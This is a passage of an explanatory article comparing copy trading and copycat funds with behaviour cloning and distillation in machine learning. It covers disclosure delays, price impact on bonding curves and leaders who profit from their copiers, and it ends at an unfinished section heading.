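# Why imitating a capable agent's outputs can fail to reproduce its performance

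## Copying an agent's outputs in markets and in machine learning

Imitation is an easy way to acquire a skill, or at least its results. Small investors repeat the trades of fund managers and politicians, and engineers train robots and language models on records of what people or stronger models have done. The imitator often performs worse than the original, even when each copied action matches. The causes vary, but some seem to occur in both fields.

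An agent is a person, a fund or an AI system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Its policy is the rule, known or unknown, that it uses to choose an action based on what it knows. An output is any part of the agent's work that an observer can see, such as a trade, a chess move, an answer or a piece of code. For example, a fund manager's policy might draw on company accounts, conversations with suppliers and a sense of when other investors have become too excited, while the output is one line in a filing that lists 10,000 shares of a company.

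The replication gap is the performance of the leader or teacher minus that of the copier or student, on the same measure. If a trader earns 12% in a year and an account that copies her earns 9%, the gap is 3 percentage points. If a teacher model solves 80 out of 100 problems and its student solves 62, the gap is 18 percentage points. Comparing a leader's return before fees with a copier's return after fees would mix the cost of the copying service with the quality of the copy.

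### Copy trading

A copy trading service links an investor's account to a leader's account and automatically repeats each of the leader's trades. *Copy Trading and the Rise of the Shadow Intermediary*, a 2026 law review article by Guan, dates the practice to the mid-to-late 2000s. Copy trading now covers shares, cryptocurrencies, foreign currencies and commodities, and the copiers are overwhelmingly retail investors, individuals who invest their own money.

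The scale of copy trading is hard to measure because platforms publish different kinds of numbers. ZuluTrade advertises more than 30 million accounts and 2 million leaders, and the US app dub has announced a million downloads. Neither platform's numbers show how much money is invested by copying leaders. Assets under management are a better measure. According to Guan, Autopilot, another US platform, reported more than $450 million under management in a regulatory filing of February 2026. Autopilot advertises more than $1.2 billion on an undated page for recruiting leaders. The filing's figure is safer, though the business may well have grown since.

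Platforms differ in whom they let users copy and in how they learn what the leader did. On ZuluTrade and eToro, the leader is usually an ordinary trader who signed up for the role. Followers on ZuluTrade often know the leader only by a username. Other services automatically copy the trades of celebrities, hedge fund managers and politicians, most of whom never agreed to it. Others, such as Iris, publish the trades and let users decide whether to repeat them.

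The replication gap depends most on where the platform gets its data. When the leader trades on the platform, the software can pass on each order almost immediately, but for a politician or a billionaire, the platform has to wait for a public filing. The dub app has promised users the leader's trades at the "same time, same price". For a member of Congress, this promise can hold only for the portfolio the platform rebuilds from filings, because the member's own trade may be weeks old.

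The leader may not be a good trader. ZuluTrade accepts anyone as a leader, and eToro asks for two months of trading history, a real name and a minimum investment. A follower who copies a poor trader perfectly has a replication gap of zero but still loses money. Fees can also create a gap even when the copying is exact. An $89.99 annual subscription to dub takes about 9 percentage points off the annual return of a $1,000 account, but about 0.09 points off that of a $100,000 account.

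A copier can even outperform the agent it copies. Stanciuc (2026), in *5,000 investors still copy the AI trader who blew up*, reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost 67% in July 2026, while some 5,000 retail investors mirrored its stock picks on Autopilot without its leverage. Leverage is borrowed money that enlarges both gains and losses, so an account that holds the same stocks without it falls less in a bad month and rises less in a good one. A partial copy can therefore beat the original for a while, and comparing their returns over one month is a poor way to judge how faithful the copy is.

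### The disclosure rules behind delayed copying

Copying people who never agreed to it depends on laws that force them to publish. Three US rules supply most of the material.

Large investment managers file Form 13F with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Congress created the requirement in 1975 to make more information about institutional holdings public. It applies to managers with discretion over at least $100 million of certain securities, mainly US exchange-traded shares, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026). They must list each holding as of the end of the calendar quarter, with its number of shares and market value, and file within 45 days. People who manage only their own accounts don't have to file, and managers can ask the SEC to keep a position confidential temporarily.

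The form lists a manager's holdings at the end of the quarter, not the trades made during it. A manager who bought a stock on 1 July 2026 and still held it on 30 September had until 16 November to report it, 138 days after the purchase (the 45-day deadline fell on a Saturday). A manager who bought on 2 July and sold everything on 20 September had nothing to report. The form also leaves out short sales, which are bets that a price will fall, so a reader may see a holding without the short sale that justified it.

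Mutual funds and most exchange-traded funds report their complete portfolios on a different form, N-PORT. Under the current rule, described in the SEC's *Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026), a fund reports its holdings for every month, but the public sees only those for the third month of each fiscal quarter, up to 60 days after the quarter ends. In 2024 the SEC decided to publish every month's holdings, again after 60 days. It later postponed that change to November 2027, and in February 2026 it proposed keeping publication quarterly instead.

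The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that the ban on insider trading applies to members of Congress and required them to disclose individual trades. The House Ethics Committee's *Financial Disclosure* page gives the deadline for transactions above $1,000 as 30 days after the filer learns of the trade or 45 days after the trade, whichever comes first. Someone copying a member who files on time therefore waits at most about six weeks, and sees the date of each purchase or sale, whereas a 13F filing shows only holdings. Some members file late, and Guan describes enforcement as limited and the fine as negligible. Even so, two exchange-traded funds, NANC and GOP, build their portfolios from the disclosed trades of Democratic and Republican members, respectively.

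This source of trades may not last. Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reports that a bill to stop members of Congress buying new stocks fell seven votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate in September 2026, after Republicans had attached a voter identification requirement. The bill would have required public notice 7 to 14 days before a member sold a stock, so a copier who read the notice could have sold first. On 4 December, ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026) confirmed that members could still trade under the 30- and 45-day deadlines. It reported that a House vote was expected the following week on a wider bill that would also cover the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court.

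### Behaviour cloning and distillation

In machine learning the raw material is a demonstration, a recorded sequence of situations and the actions an expert took in them. Behaviour cloning turns imitation into a prediction problem: given the recorded situation, predict the expert's action. For a self-driving car the situations could be camera images and the actions the angles at which a human driver held the wheel. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

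$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the expert did in it, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the model gives to that action. The formula includes neither the expert's goal nor whether the car arrived. After training, the model drives without the expert, so small mistakes can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers.

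Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Distillation from text trains the student on only the picked tokens, while distillation from full probabilities trains it to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities at every step.

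Suppose that at some point in a sentence the teacher assigns a probability of 60% to "Tuesday", 30% to "Wednesday" and 10% to everything else, and the software picks "Tuesday". The text would contain the same word if the teacher had been 99% sure of it, so a student with only one copy of the text cannot learn that "Wednesday" was a serious possibility, as it could from the probabilities.

The two forms are closer in theory than the example suggests. Write $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. Distillation from full probabilities usually minimises the cross-entropy

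$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Distillation from text minimises $-\log p_S(v)$ for the one token that the software picked. If the software draws tokens at random according to $p_T$, the average of this second quantity over many draws is exactly the first. With enough samples of the same passage, then, text alone would reveal the 60, the 30 and the 10. In practice the student may see a given passage once. And if the software always picks the likeliest token, no number of repetitions brings the rest back.

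The form of distillation a developer can use usually depends on their access to the teacher. Someone who runs the teacher can read all its probabilities, while an outside customer normally gets text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Distillation from text is in effect behaviour cloning with a model as the expert. The situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token.

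### The common structure

In all these cases, the agent at time $t$ knows $x_t$, which includes everything that bears on its choice, and its policy turns that into an action, $a_t = \pi(x_t)$. An observer records $r_t$, which contains part of $x_t$ and part of $a_t$. The copier receives this record after a delay and must act from it, without access to the full $x_t$ or to $\pi$.

Information missing from the record limits how well a copier can perform. If the agent acts differently in two situations that look identical in the record, a student trained on that record has to treat them alike, and more data of the same kind will not help. A copy trader faces a similar limit. Suppose a fund manager sells one stock because she has found a problem in the company's accounts, and another because a client wants his money back. The copier accurately repeats both sales, although only the problem in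 the accounts gives him a reason to sell.

Delay is mostly a problem in copy trading, because the trader repeats the leader's actions one by one and needs the leader to keep trading. A cloned or distilled model instead learns a rule from the expert's past actions and then applies it without the expert. The rule is often applied to situations the expert never met, which is mostly a problem for trained models.

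A copier can lose performance at five points:

- When: the copier acts after the agent did, and the opportunity may have shrunk in the meantime.
- Which: someone has to choose whom to copy and which of their actions to keep, and may choose the lucky ones.
- How much: the record may contain the action without the size of the bet or the confidence behind it.
- Why: the agent may have acted on information, or for a purpose, that the record leaves out.
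- What to do next: the copier's own actions may lead to a place where the record has no example to follow.

Treating markets and machine learning together is an argument by analogy, based on this shared structure. A measured loss in one field does not by itself predict a loss of the same size in the other. Each of the five points needs its own evidence that the two fields share a mechanism and not just similar results.

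### Where the comparison breaks down

A trade becomes less profitable as others copy it, even if they have a complete record of the leader's trades and copy them without error. Suppose a share costs $100 now and will be worth $110 next month. The leader buys it and stands to gain $10. Her purchase and those of the first copiers push the price to $106, so a later copier who buys the same share stands to gain only $4. If enough people follow to push the price to $110, the last of them gains nothing.

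Copying can also hurt the agent being copied. When the SEC proposed to keep fund disclosure quarterly, one of its reasons was that outsiders might infer a fund's strategy from more frequent reports and trade on it in ways that raise the fund's costs. This is a regulator's judgment of the risk, not a measurement, but it assumes, as any trader would, that a good trading idea becomes less profitable as others use it.

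A correct proof stays valid no matter how many people copy it or how quickly they do so. The same is true of working code or a right answer to a chemistry question. A company may lose customers when a rival distils its model, but the model's answers stay as correct as they were. Part of a copy trader's loss comes from a moved price, but a student model's arithmetic errors have no such cause, so its replication gap needs another explanation.

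Some outputs of AI systems lose value with use, much as trades do. Forecasts of share prices are the obvious case, and a report of a software flaw may earn a reward only for whoever files it first. The important distinction is whether an output's value depends on how many others already have it, which is not exactly the same as the distinction between finance and AI.

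## Late and infrequent disclosure

Someone who copies a fund from its public reports sees each portfolio some weeks after the date it describes and cannot see what the fund did between reports. To measure what this costs, researchers use a fund's old reports to calculate what a copycat fund, one that buys the holdings another fund has disclosed, would have earned.

### How researchers simulate a copycat fund

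The simulation starts from a snapshot of the fund's holdings on a reporting date. Once the report would have become public, it buys the same stocks in the same proportions and holds them until the next report appears, then repeats the process. If snapshots are taken every $T$ months and become public $L$ months later, the copy is always between $L$ and $L+T$ months out of date.

*Copycat Funds* (Frank, Poterba and colleagues, 2004) used the US rules of the 1990s, when funds reported their holdings every six months and had 60 days to do so. The copycat funds in the study were therefore two to eight months behind the originals. Suppose a fund reports its holdings as of 31 December and 30 June. If it sells a stock on 5 January, the copier still buys that stock at the end of February and keeps it until the end of August.

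A simulated copy also has some advantages over a real one. Frank and colleagues let it trade at recorded market prices without paying the spread between buying and selling prices, and simulated orders cannot move prices.

### Average results in the United States

Frank and colleagues followed 20 large US funds with high fees from 1992 to 1999. Over the six months after each disclosure, the funds earned an average of 8.94% before expenses and their copies earned 8.52%, a gap of 0.42 percentage points. The funds charged 1.44% a year, while the copies paid an assumed 0.20%, the rate of a cheap index fund. After expenses, the copies earned 0.24 points more, which was not statistically significant. In a broader sample of 100 large funds, the funds led by 0.13 points before expenses, and the copies led by a statistically significant 0.25 points after expenses.

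The copies also matched the originals less closely as the snapshots aged. In the high-fee sample, the typical monthly difference between fund and copy grew from 0.8 points in the first three months to 1.1 points in the next three. An earlier version of the study found a larger gap for funds that traded more.

Verbeek and Wang (2013), in *Better than the original?*, used far more data and similarly found that copies performed about as well as their targets on average after costs. A longer version of the study, in Wang's thesis *Information Content of Mutual Fund Portfolio Disclosure*, covers 3,046 US funds from 1985 to 2008. After all costs, the copies outperformed their targets by 0.02% a month, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

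The copies nearly tied with the funds because their expenses were lower. The average fund charged 1.26% a year, while the copies paid an assumed 0.20%, as in the earlier study. Before expenses, but after deducting the copies' trading costs, the copies trailed by 0.07% a month, or about 0.8% a year. Deducting those costs makes the comparison fair, because a fund's published return already reflects the cost of its trades. An investor may not care where the money comes from, but lower expenses are not evidence that a copy reproduced the manager's decisions well.

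The copies did better after 2004, when the SEC made quarterly reports compulsory. Among the 1,601 funds that existed both before and after the change, the copies' net return relative to the originals improved by 0.05 points a month. Across all funds the improvement was 0.02 points and could have been chance. The average gap also became much steadier from month to month.

Two of Wang's other results count against the idea that the extra reports made the copies better. The copies improved just as much for 241 funds that had already been reporting about four times a year by choice. And when Wang copied the same funds both quarterly and half-yearly, the quarterly copies earned about 0.1 points a year more before trading costs and nothing more after them. Wang's explanation is that the reports became a better guide to how the funds actually invested, perhaps because managers did less window dressing,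 which means buying presentable stocks just before a reporting date. The gap between a copy and the original can also narrow because the original does worse once its rivals see more of its holdings.

Real copycat funds have done worse than the simulated ones. Phillips, Pukthuanthong and Rau, in *Detecting Superior Mutual Fund Managers*, searched US data from 1991 to 2013 for funds whose portfolio changes matched at least 75% of another fund's changes one period earlier, at least twice in a row. They found few, with a median of 19 a year after 2004. Abnormal return, or alpha, is return above that of a benchmark with similar risk or similar stocks. In the first year of copying, it was about 2.5% for the targets and about −0.6% for the copiers. The gap of about 3 points can't all be due to late information, since the copiers were typically small, expensive funds that were losing investors, and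 simulated copies don't have these problems.

### Daily trades from 58 Australian managers

The US studies had data on the funds' reports and overall returns, but not on the trades in between. *Testing the Effect of Portfolio Holdings Disclosure* (Chen, Gallagher and Lee, 2016) uses daily transactions and monthly holdings from 58 managers of Australian share funds, covering more than 180,000 trades from 1996 to 2010. Australia did not require funds to publish their holdings, so these managers traded without copiers across the market following their reports. Large institutions are overrepresented in the sample.

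Chen and colleagues measured abnormal return by comparing each stock with others of similar size, book value relative to price and recent returns. They simulated copies with snapshots every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months and lags of 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, and assumed that a copy's trading costs equalled the original's. Across all the managers, the average gap was close to zero. With monthly snapshots and a one-month lag, the copies trailed by 0.12% a year. Only one of the 16 combinations, yearly snapshots with a one-month lag, gave a statistically significant gap, 0.36%.

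The average combines large gaps in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues ranked the managers by their abnormal return and split them into quarters of about 15 funds each. For the best quarter, the copies trailed by these amounts, in percentage points a year:

| Snapshot every | No lag | 1-month lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
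| 3 months | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| 6 months | 0.76 | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.53 | 0.79 |
| 12 months | 1.14 | 1.98 | 1.85 | 1.61 | 0.84 |

All of these gaps are statistically significant except those with a 12-month lag. Even 0.97% is more than the 0.3% to 0.7% that such managers typically charged institutions, so a copier who saved the whole fee would still have earned less than the managers' clients.

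Copies of the worst-performing quarter of managers often beat the originals. Their lead ranged from 0.15% with monthly snapshots and a one-month lag, which could be chance, to 2.26% with yearly snapshots and a 12-month lag. The weakest managers seem to have sold stocks that went on to do better than the ones they bought, so copiers did better by making those trades late or missing them.

#### What hindsight does to the ranking

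Chen and colleagues ranked the managers by their returns over the whole period, which no copier could have known in advance. They treat this as a worst case for the funds, since it lets the copier pick the best managers. But this ranking also exaggerates the gap at both ends.

Suppose every manager were equally skilled, and luck in the trades between snapshots raised or lowered each one's return by 1%. The lucky managers would rank at the top. Copies of their portfolios would miss the lucky trades and trail them by 1%, although no skill had been lost. Copies of the unlucky managers' portfolios would beat them by 1% because they would miss the unlucky trades.

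Wang's results suggest that hindsight doesn't explain the whole pattern. Wang ranked US funds only by their returns over the previous 12 months, which a copier could have known at the time, and found the same split in later performance. Copies of the top tenth trailed their targets by 0.11% a month after costs, or about 1.3% a year, while copies of the bottom tenth led theirs by 0.09% a month.

Those copies of recent winners still earned more than nine of the ten groups of active funds. Much of this advantage came from momentum, the tendency of recently rising stocks to keep rising for a while. The advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for momentum.

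#### Why a longer wait does not cost more

In every row of the table, the gap for the best funds was smaller with a 12-month lag than with a one-month lag. If a manager's information lost its value gradually, the gap should have widened with every extra month. With monthly snapshots, it rose from 0.46% with no lag to 0.97% with a one-month lag, then fell to 0.64% with a 12-month lag. With quarterly snapshots, it was already 1.00% with no lag.

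The no-lag column shows the effect of missed trades alone, because that copier receives every snapshot immediately and misses only the trades the manager has made since. Missed trades account for about half to nearly all of the gap at a one-month lag, although the samples differ slightly between columns. In most rows, the first month of delay widens the gap further, but additional delay explains little of it.

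A likely reason is that the best managers' trades paid off within weeks. A copier who trades a month late has already missed most of the profit, so waiting another eleven months loses little more. Chen and colleagues add that the stocks managers bought did better at first than the stocks they sold, but that this lead tends to reverse later, which would explain why the gap eventually narrows. Phillips and colleagues studied real copycats and reached a compatible conclusion, that if superior managers exist, they exploit information that goes stale in less than a quarter.

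Chen and colleagues also conclude that less frequent reporting widens the gap. Their figures show this, but the size of the effect is doubtful. A yearly copy with a one-month lag holds a snapshot that is 1 to 13 months old. Over the year, it holds roughly the same portfolios as monthly copies with lags of 1 to 12 months would hold in turn. At the lags tested, those monthly copies trail by 0.64% to 0.97%, so the yearly copy should trail by a similar amount, but it trails by 1.98%. The excess may come from chance among 15 funds, from the incomplete years that the yearly figures leave out, or from something peculiar to the date of the annual snapshot. The monthly figures are therefore a safer guide to what the copier loses.

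### The return gap and trading between reports

An outsider can estimate the value of a fund's unseen trades without access to any of them. Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng (2008), in *Unobserved Actions of Mutual Funds*, compared the return a fund reported with the return its last disclosed holdings would have earned. With expenses treated alike on both sides, their return gap is

$$\text{return gap} = R_{\text{fund}} - (R_{\text{holdings}} - e)$$

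where $R_{\text{fund}}$ is what the fund's investors earned, $R_{\text{holdings}}$ is the return on the disclosed portfolio and $e$ is the fund's expenses. Suppose investors earned 4.0% in a quarter, the disclosed stocks returned 3.5% and expenses were 0.3%. The return gap is $4.0 - (3.5 - 0.3) = 0.8$ percentage points. Something the fund did after the snapshot added that much, net of the cost of doing it. (Holdings that the manager kept confidential can contribute as well.)

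Unlike the replication gap, the return gap ignores the reporting lag and subtracts the fund's expenses from the disclosed portfolio's return, which isolates the effect of the manager's unseen actions. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the findings, these actions persistently created value for some managers and destroyed it for others, and a fund's return gap predicted its later performance. Luck alone would not produce such persistent differences, so the result supports the view that some of the missed trades reflect skill.

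Handley (2013), in *Better Than the Original?*, a summary of Verbeek and Wang's study for investment professionals, points out that the return gap measures the part of a fund's outperformance that copycats can't get. Copying a fund with a large positive return gap may therefore work poorly even if the fund itself is a good investment.

Puckett and Yan (2011), in *The Interim Trading Skills of Institutional Investors*, studied the unseen trades directly, using a large private database of institutional transactions. They found that institutions earned abnormal returns on trades within the quarter and that the ability to do so persisted. After trading costs, these trades added 0.20% to 0.26% a year to the average fund's abnormal return. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same average in Australia, where quarterly snapshots understated managers' abnormal return by 0.18% a year. Because the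 results from the two countries agree, the small average loss is one of the more reliable estimates here. The much larger loss for the best managers depends more on how those managers are identified.

### Copying Berkshire Hathaway

Late copying appears to have worked far better with Berkshire Hathaway, the company through which Warren Buffett invests. *Imitation Is the Sincerest Form of Flattery* (Martin and Puthenpurackal, 2008) studied a portfolio that copied Berkshire's disclosed holdings. According to Market Oracle's *A Simple, Incredible System that's Beaten the Market by 10% a Year*, such a strategy beat the market by 11% a year over about three decades from 1976. The article also describes a simpler version, which held Buffett's ten largest positions in equal amounts, updated them with each quarterly filing, and reportedly beat the market by 10% a year from 2000 to 2008. The article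 is promoting the method, so the exact margins may be unreliable.

The most likely explanation for the contrast is that Berkshire's information lost its value slowly. Suppose a stock outperforms steadily for five years after Buffett buys it. A copier who buys four and a half months later, about the longest delay under the quarterly filing rules, misses 7.5% of the outperformance. If the outperformance lasted only three months, the same copier would miss all of it. The Australian managers' best trades seem to have been closer to the three-month case.

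A copier who beat the market may still not have matched Berkshire, whose own return also reflected leverage. Berkshire's record shows that late copying can be profitable when the leader's ideas last for years. But because people study Berkshire for its success, its record doesn't show how often a copier could have found such a leader in time.

### Trades by members of Congress

The return on a stock trade by a member of Congress, measured from the trade date, shows how well the member chose, but a copier can earn only the return from the filing date. The same limit applies to NANC and GOP, the two exchange-traded funds built on congressional filings.

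Suppose a member buys a stock at \$50 and reports the purchase 40 days later, when the price is \$55. Six months after the purchase, the price is \$56. The member has gained 12%, while someone who copied the trade on the filing date has gained 1.8%. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a copier's return from a headline about the member's gain.

How much a copier loses from the delay depends on whether the member had an advantage. Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues (2022), in *Do Senators and House Members Beat the Stock Market?*, found no sign that members' purchases after the STOCK Act beat comparable stocks on average. If they didn't, a copier of the typical member loses little by being late. But Wei and Zhou (2025), in *Captain Gains on Capitol Hill*, found that the few lawmakers who rose to leadership positions performed like similar colleagues beforehand and outperformed them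 by about 47 percentage points a year afterwards.

The delay could therefore matter most for leaders' trades. If their advantage comes from news that breaks within days, it will be gone by the filing date, but if it comes from contracts or laws that take months to arrive, some of it could remain. A large return measured from the trade date is consistent with both cases.

### Records that keep only the final state

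A coding agent might find a fault by adding a line to print a variable, reading the output and deleting the line. The finished file is the same as if the agent had never added the line. Similarly, a fund's quarterly filing does not show a stock that the fund bought and sold within the quarter. Both records omit an action that helped produce the result, because the agent or fund later undid it.

Behaviour cloning needs pairs of states and actions, $(s_t, a_t)$, but a record that saves only every tenth state contains just $s_0, s_{10}, s_{20}$ and so on. With three possible actions at each step, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible action sequences between two saved states, and many of them may lead to the same state. A student can still learn which states tend to follow which, but it has to work out for itself which actions lead from one to the next.

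When a fund closes a profitable trade between reports, the copier misses both the profit and the lesson. A finished program, however, keeps the benefit of the deleted line, so a copy works just as well. The missing lesson matters only when a student trained on finished programs has to write or repair a new one.

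## Price impact and leaders who exploit their copiers

A copier who sees every trade immediately and repeats it exactly can still earn less than the leader, because the leader's purchase raises the price the copier pays. In most markets this increase is hard to measure, since other traders enter and leave the market between the two purchases. Some cryptocurrency platforms set prices with a published formula, so anyone can calculate the copier's disadvantage on them.

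### The imitation penalty on a bonding curve

Pump.fun is a website where anyone can create a meme coin, a cryptocurrency named after an internet joke, and start trading it within seconds. Traders there don't deal with one another. They buy tokens from a shared pool and sell them back to it, paying in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The price follows a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with each purchase and lowers it with each sale. Pump.fun's formula keeps a product constant:

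$$XY = k$$

Here $X$ is the amount of SOL in the pool and $Y$ is the number of tokens left in it. (Both include a fixed starting amount that exists only in the formula.) A trader who buys $q$ tokens must add enough SOL to restore the product, which costs

$$\frac{k}{Y-q} - \frac{k}{Y} = \frac{kq}{Y(Y-q)}$$

Suppose $k$ is 10,000 and the pool holds 100 tokens. A leader buys 10 tokens and a copier immediately buys 10 more. Later the leader sells and the copier immediately sells too. Nobody else trades, and there are no fees.

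| Step | SOL paid or received | Tokens left in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Leader buys 10 | pays 11.11 | 90 |
| Copier buys 10 | pays 13.89 | 80 |
| Leader sells 10 | receives 13.89 | 90 |
| Copier sells 10 | receives 11.11 | 100 |

The leader gains 2.78 SOL (25%), and the copier loses 2.78 SOL (20%). The pool ends as it began, so the leader's whole gain comes from the copier. The copier traded the same token in the same amounts as the leader, without delay.

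In *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the imitation penalty as the leader's return minus the copier's, which is the replication gap measured in returns. They prove that on this kind of curve, the penalty is positive for every copier who repeats each of the leader's trades one for one, directly after the leader.

The proof compares the two traders on a single trade. When the leader buys $q$ tokens from a pool of $Y$, the copier buys from a pool of $Y-q$ and pays $Y/(Y-2q)$ times as much. In the example, this ratio is 100/80, so the copier pays 25% more. If the leader had bought only one token, the copier would have paid about 2% more. A similar comparison shows that the copier receives less than the leader on every sale. Since the copier also pays more on every purchase, its return must be lower.

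The theorem guarantees that the copier earns a lower return than the leader, but not that the copier loses money. If other traders buy 20 tokens after the copier's purchase and hold them, the leader earns 114% and the copier 29%. The copier needs later buyers to make a profit, but the leader can profit from the copier's purchase alone.

Copying with less money hardly helps, because most of the loss comes from the leader's trades, which move the price before the copier's order arrives. A copier who buys one token after the leader's ten, for example, pays 1.25 SOL for it and gets 1.01 SOL back, a loss of 19%.

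Luo and colleagues used these formulas to estimate what copiers would have earned on real trades from the records of 6,000 pump.fun coins. Their system picked the trades worth following by using three language-model agents to assess the wallet (a blockchain account), the coin and the timing of each purchase. In the most recent part of the data, the selected wallets earned an average of 14% per coin and their copiers an estimated 3%.

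The 14% comes from recorded trades, but nobody observed the copiers. Their 3% is calculated from the formulas for someone who matched each trade immediately and in full. A real copier would usually trade later, and the leader might trade differently if others were copying it.

The copiers' profit also depended on picking exceptionally good wallets. When Luo and colleagues removed the agent that judged wallets, the leaders still earned 7.5% but the copiers lost 6.7%. Simpler statistical models also found profitable wallets whose copiers would have lost money.

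### Copying in an order book that refills

Stock exchanges and many other markets use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at 40 cents and another 100 at 42 cents. If the leader buys the first 100, a copier who buys next pays 42 cents. If the leader buys only 50, the copier can buy the other 50 at 40 cents. So if nobody else changes the order book between the two trades, the copier can match the leader's price but not beat it.

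Real order books change after the leader buys. A minute later, new sellers may have offered shares at 40 cents again, or at 38, or they may have noticed the leader's purchase and raised their prices. Jia and Sun (2027) point out in *Beyond Profit Rankings* that the imitation penalty therefore need not hold in a real market.

They tested this in October 2026 on Polymarket, a prediction market where users buy shares in the outcomes of future events. A share pays one dollar if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise. Their software watched wallets with profitable records and copied some of their purchases with real orders of about a dollar each.

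Of the 20 purchases it made, 13 cost more than the leader had paid, five cost about the same and two cost less. The median difference was one cent per share. The blockchain confirmed the copy a median of 112 seconds after the leader's trade.

An extra cent takes a larger fraction of the copier's profit when the price is higher. If the leader pays 40 cents for a winning share and the copier pays 41, the copier's profit is 59 cents instead of 60. If they pay 90 and 91 cents, the copier makes 9 cents instead of 10, a tenth less.

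The twenty purchases, worth about \$20 in total, are some evidence that copiers tend to pay more. If higher and lower prices were equally likely and the trades were independent, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. But the sample is much too small to establish the usual size of the gap.

Jia and Sun got similar results from a larger set of 283 simulated purchases, which they checked against the offers on Polymarket at the time without sending any orders. The copier would have paid more in 201 cases, the same in 61 and less in 21. The median difference was again one cent.

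Both sets probably understate what an unrestricted copier would pay. The software did not buy at more than 5 cents above the leader's price, so the sample excludes the purchases with the largest price jumps. The live orders were also too small to move prices much. Someone copying with \$10,000 could use up several of the cheapest offers and pay more for the rest.

Delay alone doesn't explain the differences in price. Of the ten live purchases that Jia and Sun describe in detail, the two slowest were confirmed after 171 and 188 seconds and cost exactly what the leader had paid. The fastest was confirmed after 46 seconds and cost a cent more. Confirmation comes some time after the purchase itself, so these figures don't show how late each copy was.

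The live account lost \$3.04 and the simulated one made a profit, mainly because they placed different bets of different sizes. The difference between their final balances is therefore a poor measure of the cost of paying a cent more.

### What one second costs on pump.fun

A simulation can better isolate the effect of delay because it can repeat the same trades with different delays. Gafarov (2026) did this in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, using a record of 200,443 coin launches on pump.fun over 88 hours in September 2026.

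The simulated follower bought a coin at the first sign that a known group was involved. A group could be several wallets that traded together or a single serial creator of coins. The follower lost money in all 32 combinations of signal, cost assumption and delay. On identical trades, waiting five seconds instead of one lowered the average return by 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

Delay was only part of the problem, since the follower lost money even with a delay of one second. It also did no better than a trader who bought coins at random. Gafarov attributes this to the group's own purchases, which have already raised the price by the time anyone can detect the group.

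Delay did far more damage to a simpler rule that ignored groups. This rule bought any coin whose pool had collected 10 SOL within two minutes of launch, and sold it within a minute. Gafarov added the costs one at a time:

| Costs included | Average return per trade |
|---|---|
| None | +5.4% |
| Fees | +3.7% |
| Fees and slippage | +0.6% |
| Fees, slippage and a 1-second delay | −9.9% |
| Fees, slippage and a 3-second delay | −11.5% |
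| Fees, slippage and a 5-second delay | −11.7% |

Slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price they get, is assumed here to be 1.5% on each purchase and sale. Copiers lost 10.5 points from the first second of delay and only 1.8 more from the next four. Similarly, for copiers of the best Australian fund managers, the first month of delay mattered more than the next eleven. In both cases, most of the opportunity seems to have gone before the slower copiers traded.

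The rule bought coins just as money was flowing into them, so it was probably more sensitive to delay than most strategies. The follower's own orders had little to do with the loss, since changing their size from 0.01 to 0.5 SOL changed the average return by less than a point. These results come from a few days of one market, and Gafarov sent no real orders. The data also couldn't represent traders who react in less than a second.

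A copier also needs time to discover whom to copy. Gafarov (2026), in *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins*, looked for teams of linked wallets that repeatedly launched coins, in ten periods between April 2024 and September 2026. Following the best teams looked very profitable in hindsight, but nine of 19 teams became recognisable only after their last launch. The simulated accounts that followed the other ten all made a profit, though three did so only if unsold coins are counted. The simulations also relied partly on links between wallets that a follower could not have known at the time.

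### How a leader can profit from being copied

In the worked example, the leader earns 25% by buying and selling before the copier does, without knowing anything about the token's value. With a second copier who also buys 10 tokens and sells last, the leader earns 61%, the first copier breaks even and the second loses 6.75 SOL. The leader's profit grows with the number of copiers, even if the token is worthless.

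A leader who knows this can choose trades for their effect on followers. In an ordinary pump-and-dump scheme, a manipulator buys a cheap stock, uses false claims to persuade others to buy it, and sells to them at the higher price. Guan points out that copy trading removes the need for persuasion, because followers' accounts buy automatically. This may also make the leader harder to sue, since US securities fraud claims usually depend on a false statement and the leader has made none.

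Meme coins make the scheme even easier, because the leader can create the coin. Luo and colleagues describe leaders who build up an attractive trading record, buy a new coin before anyone else can, hide the size of their stake by spreading it across wallets that look unrelated, and sell once enough copiers have bought.

Luo and colleagues found that in roughly a quarter of the coins they studied, wallets other than the creator's bought within the same block as the coin's creation, a span of about 0.4 seconds. An independent trader could hardly react so fast, so they treat these purchases as a sign of coordination. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that copiers were the target. Coins with these early purchases rose and fell much like the others, which suggests that the purchases mostly change who gets the profit.

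#### When the platform pays the leader

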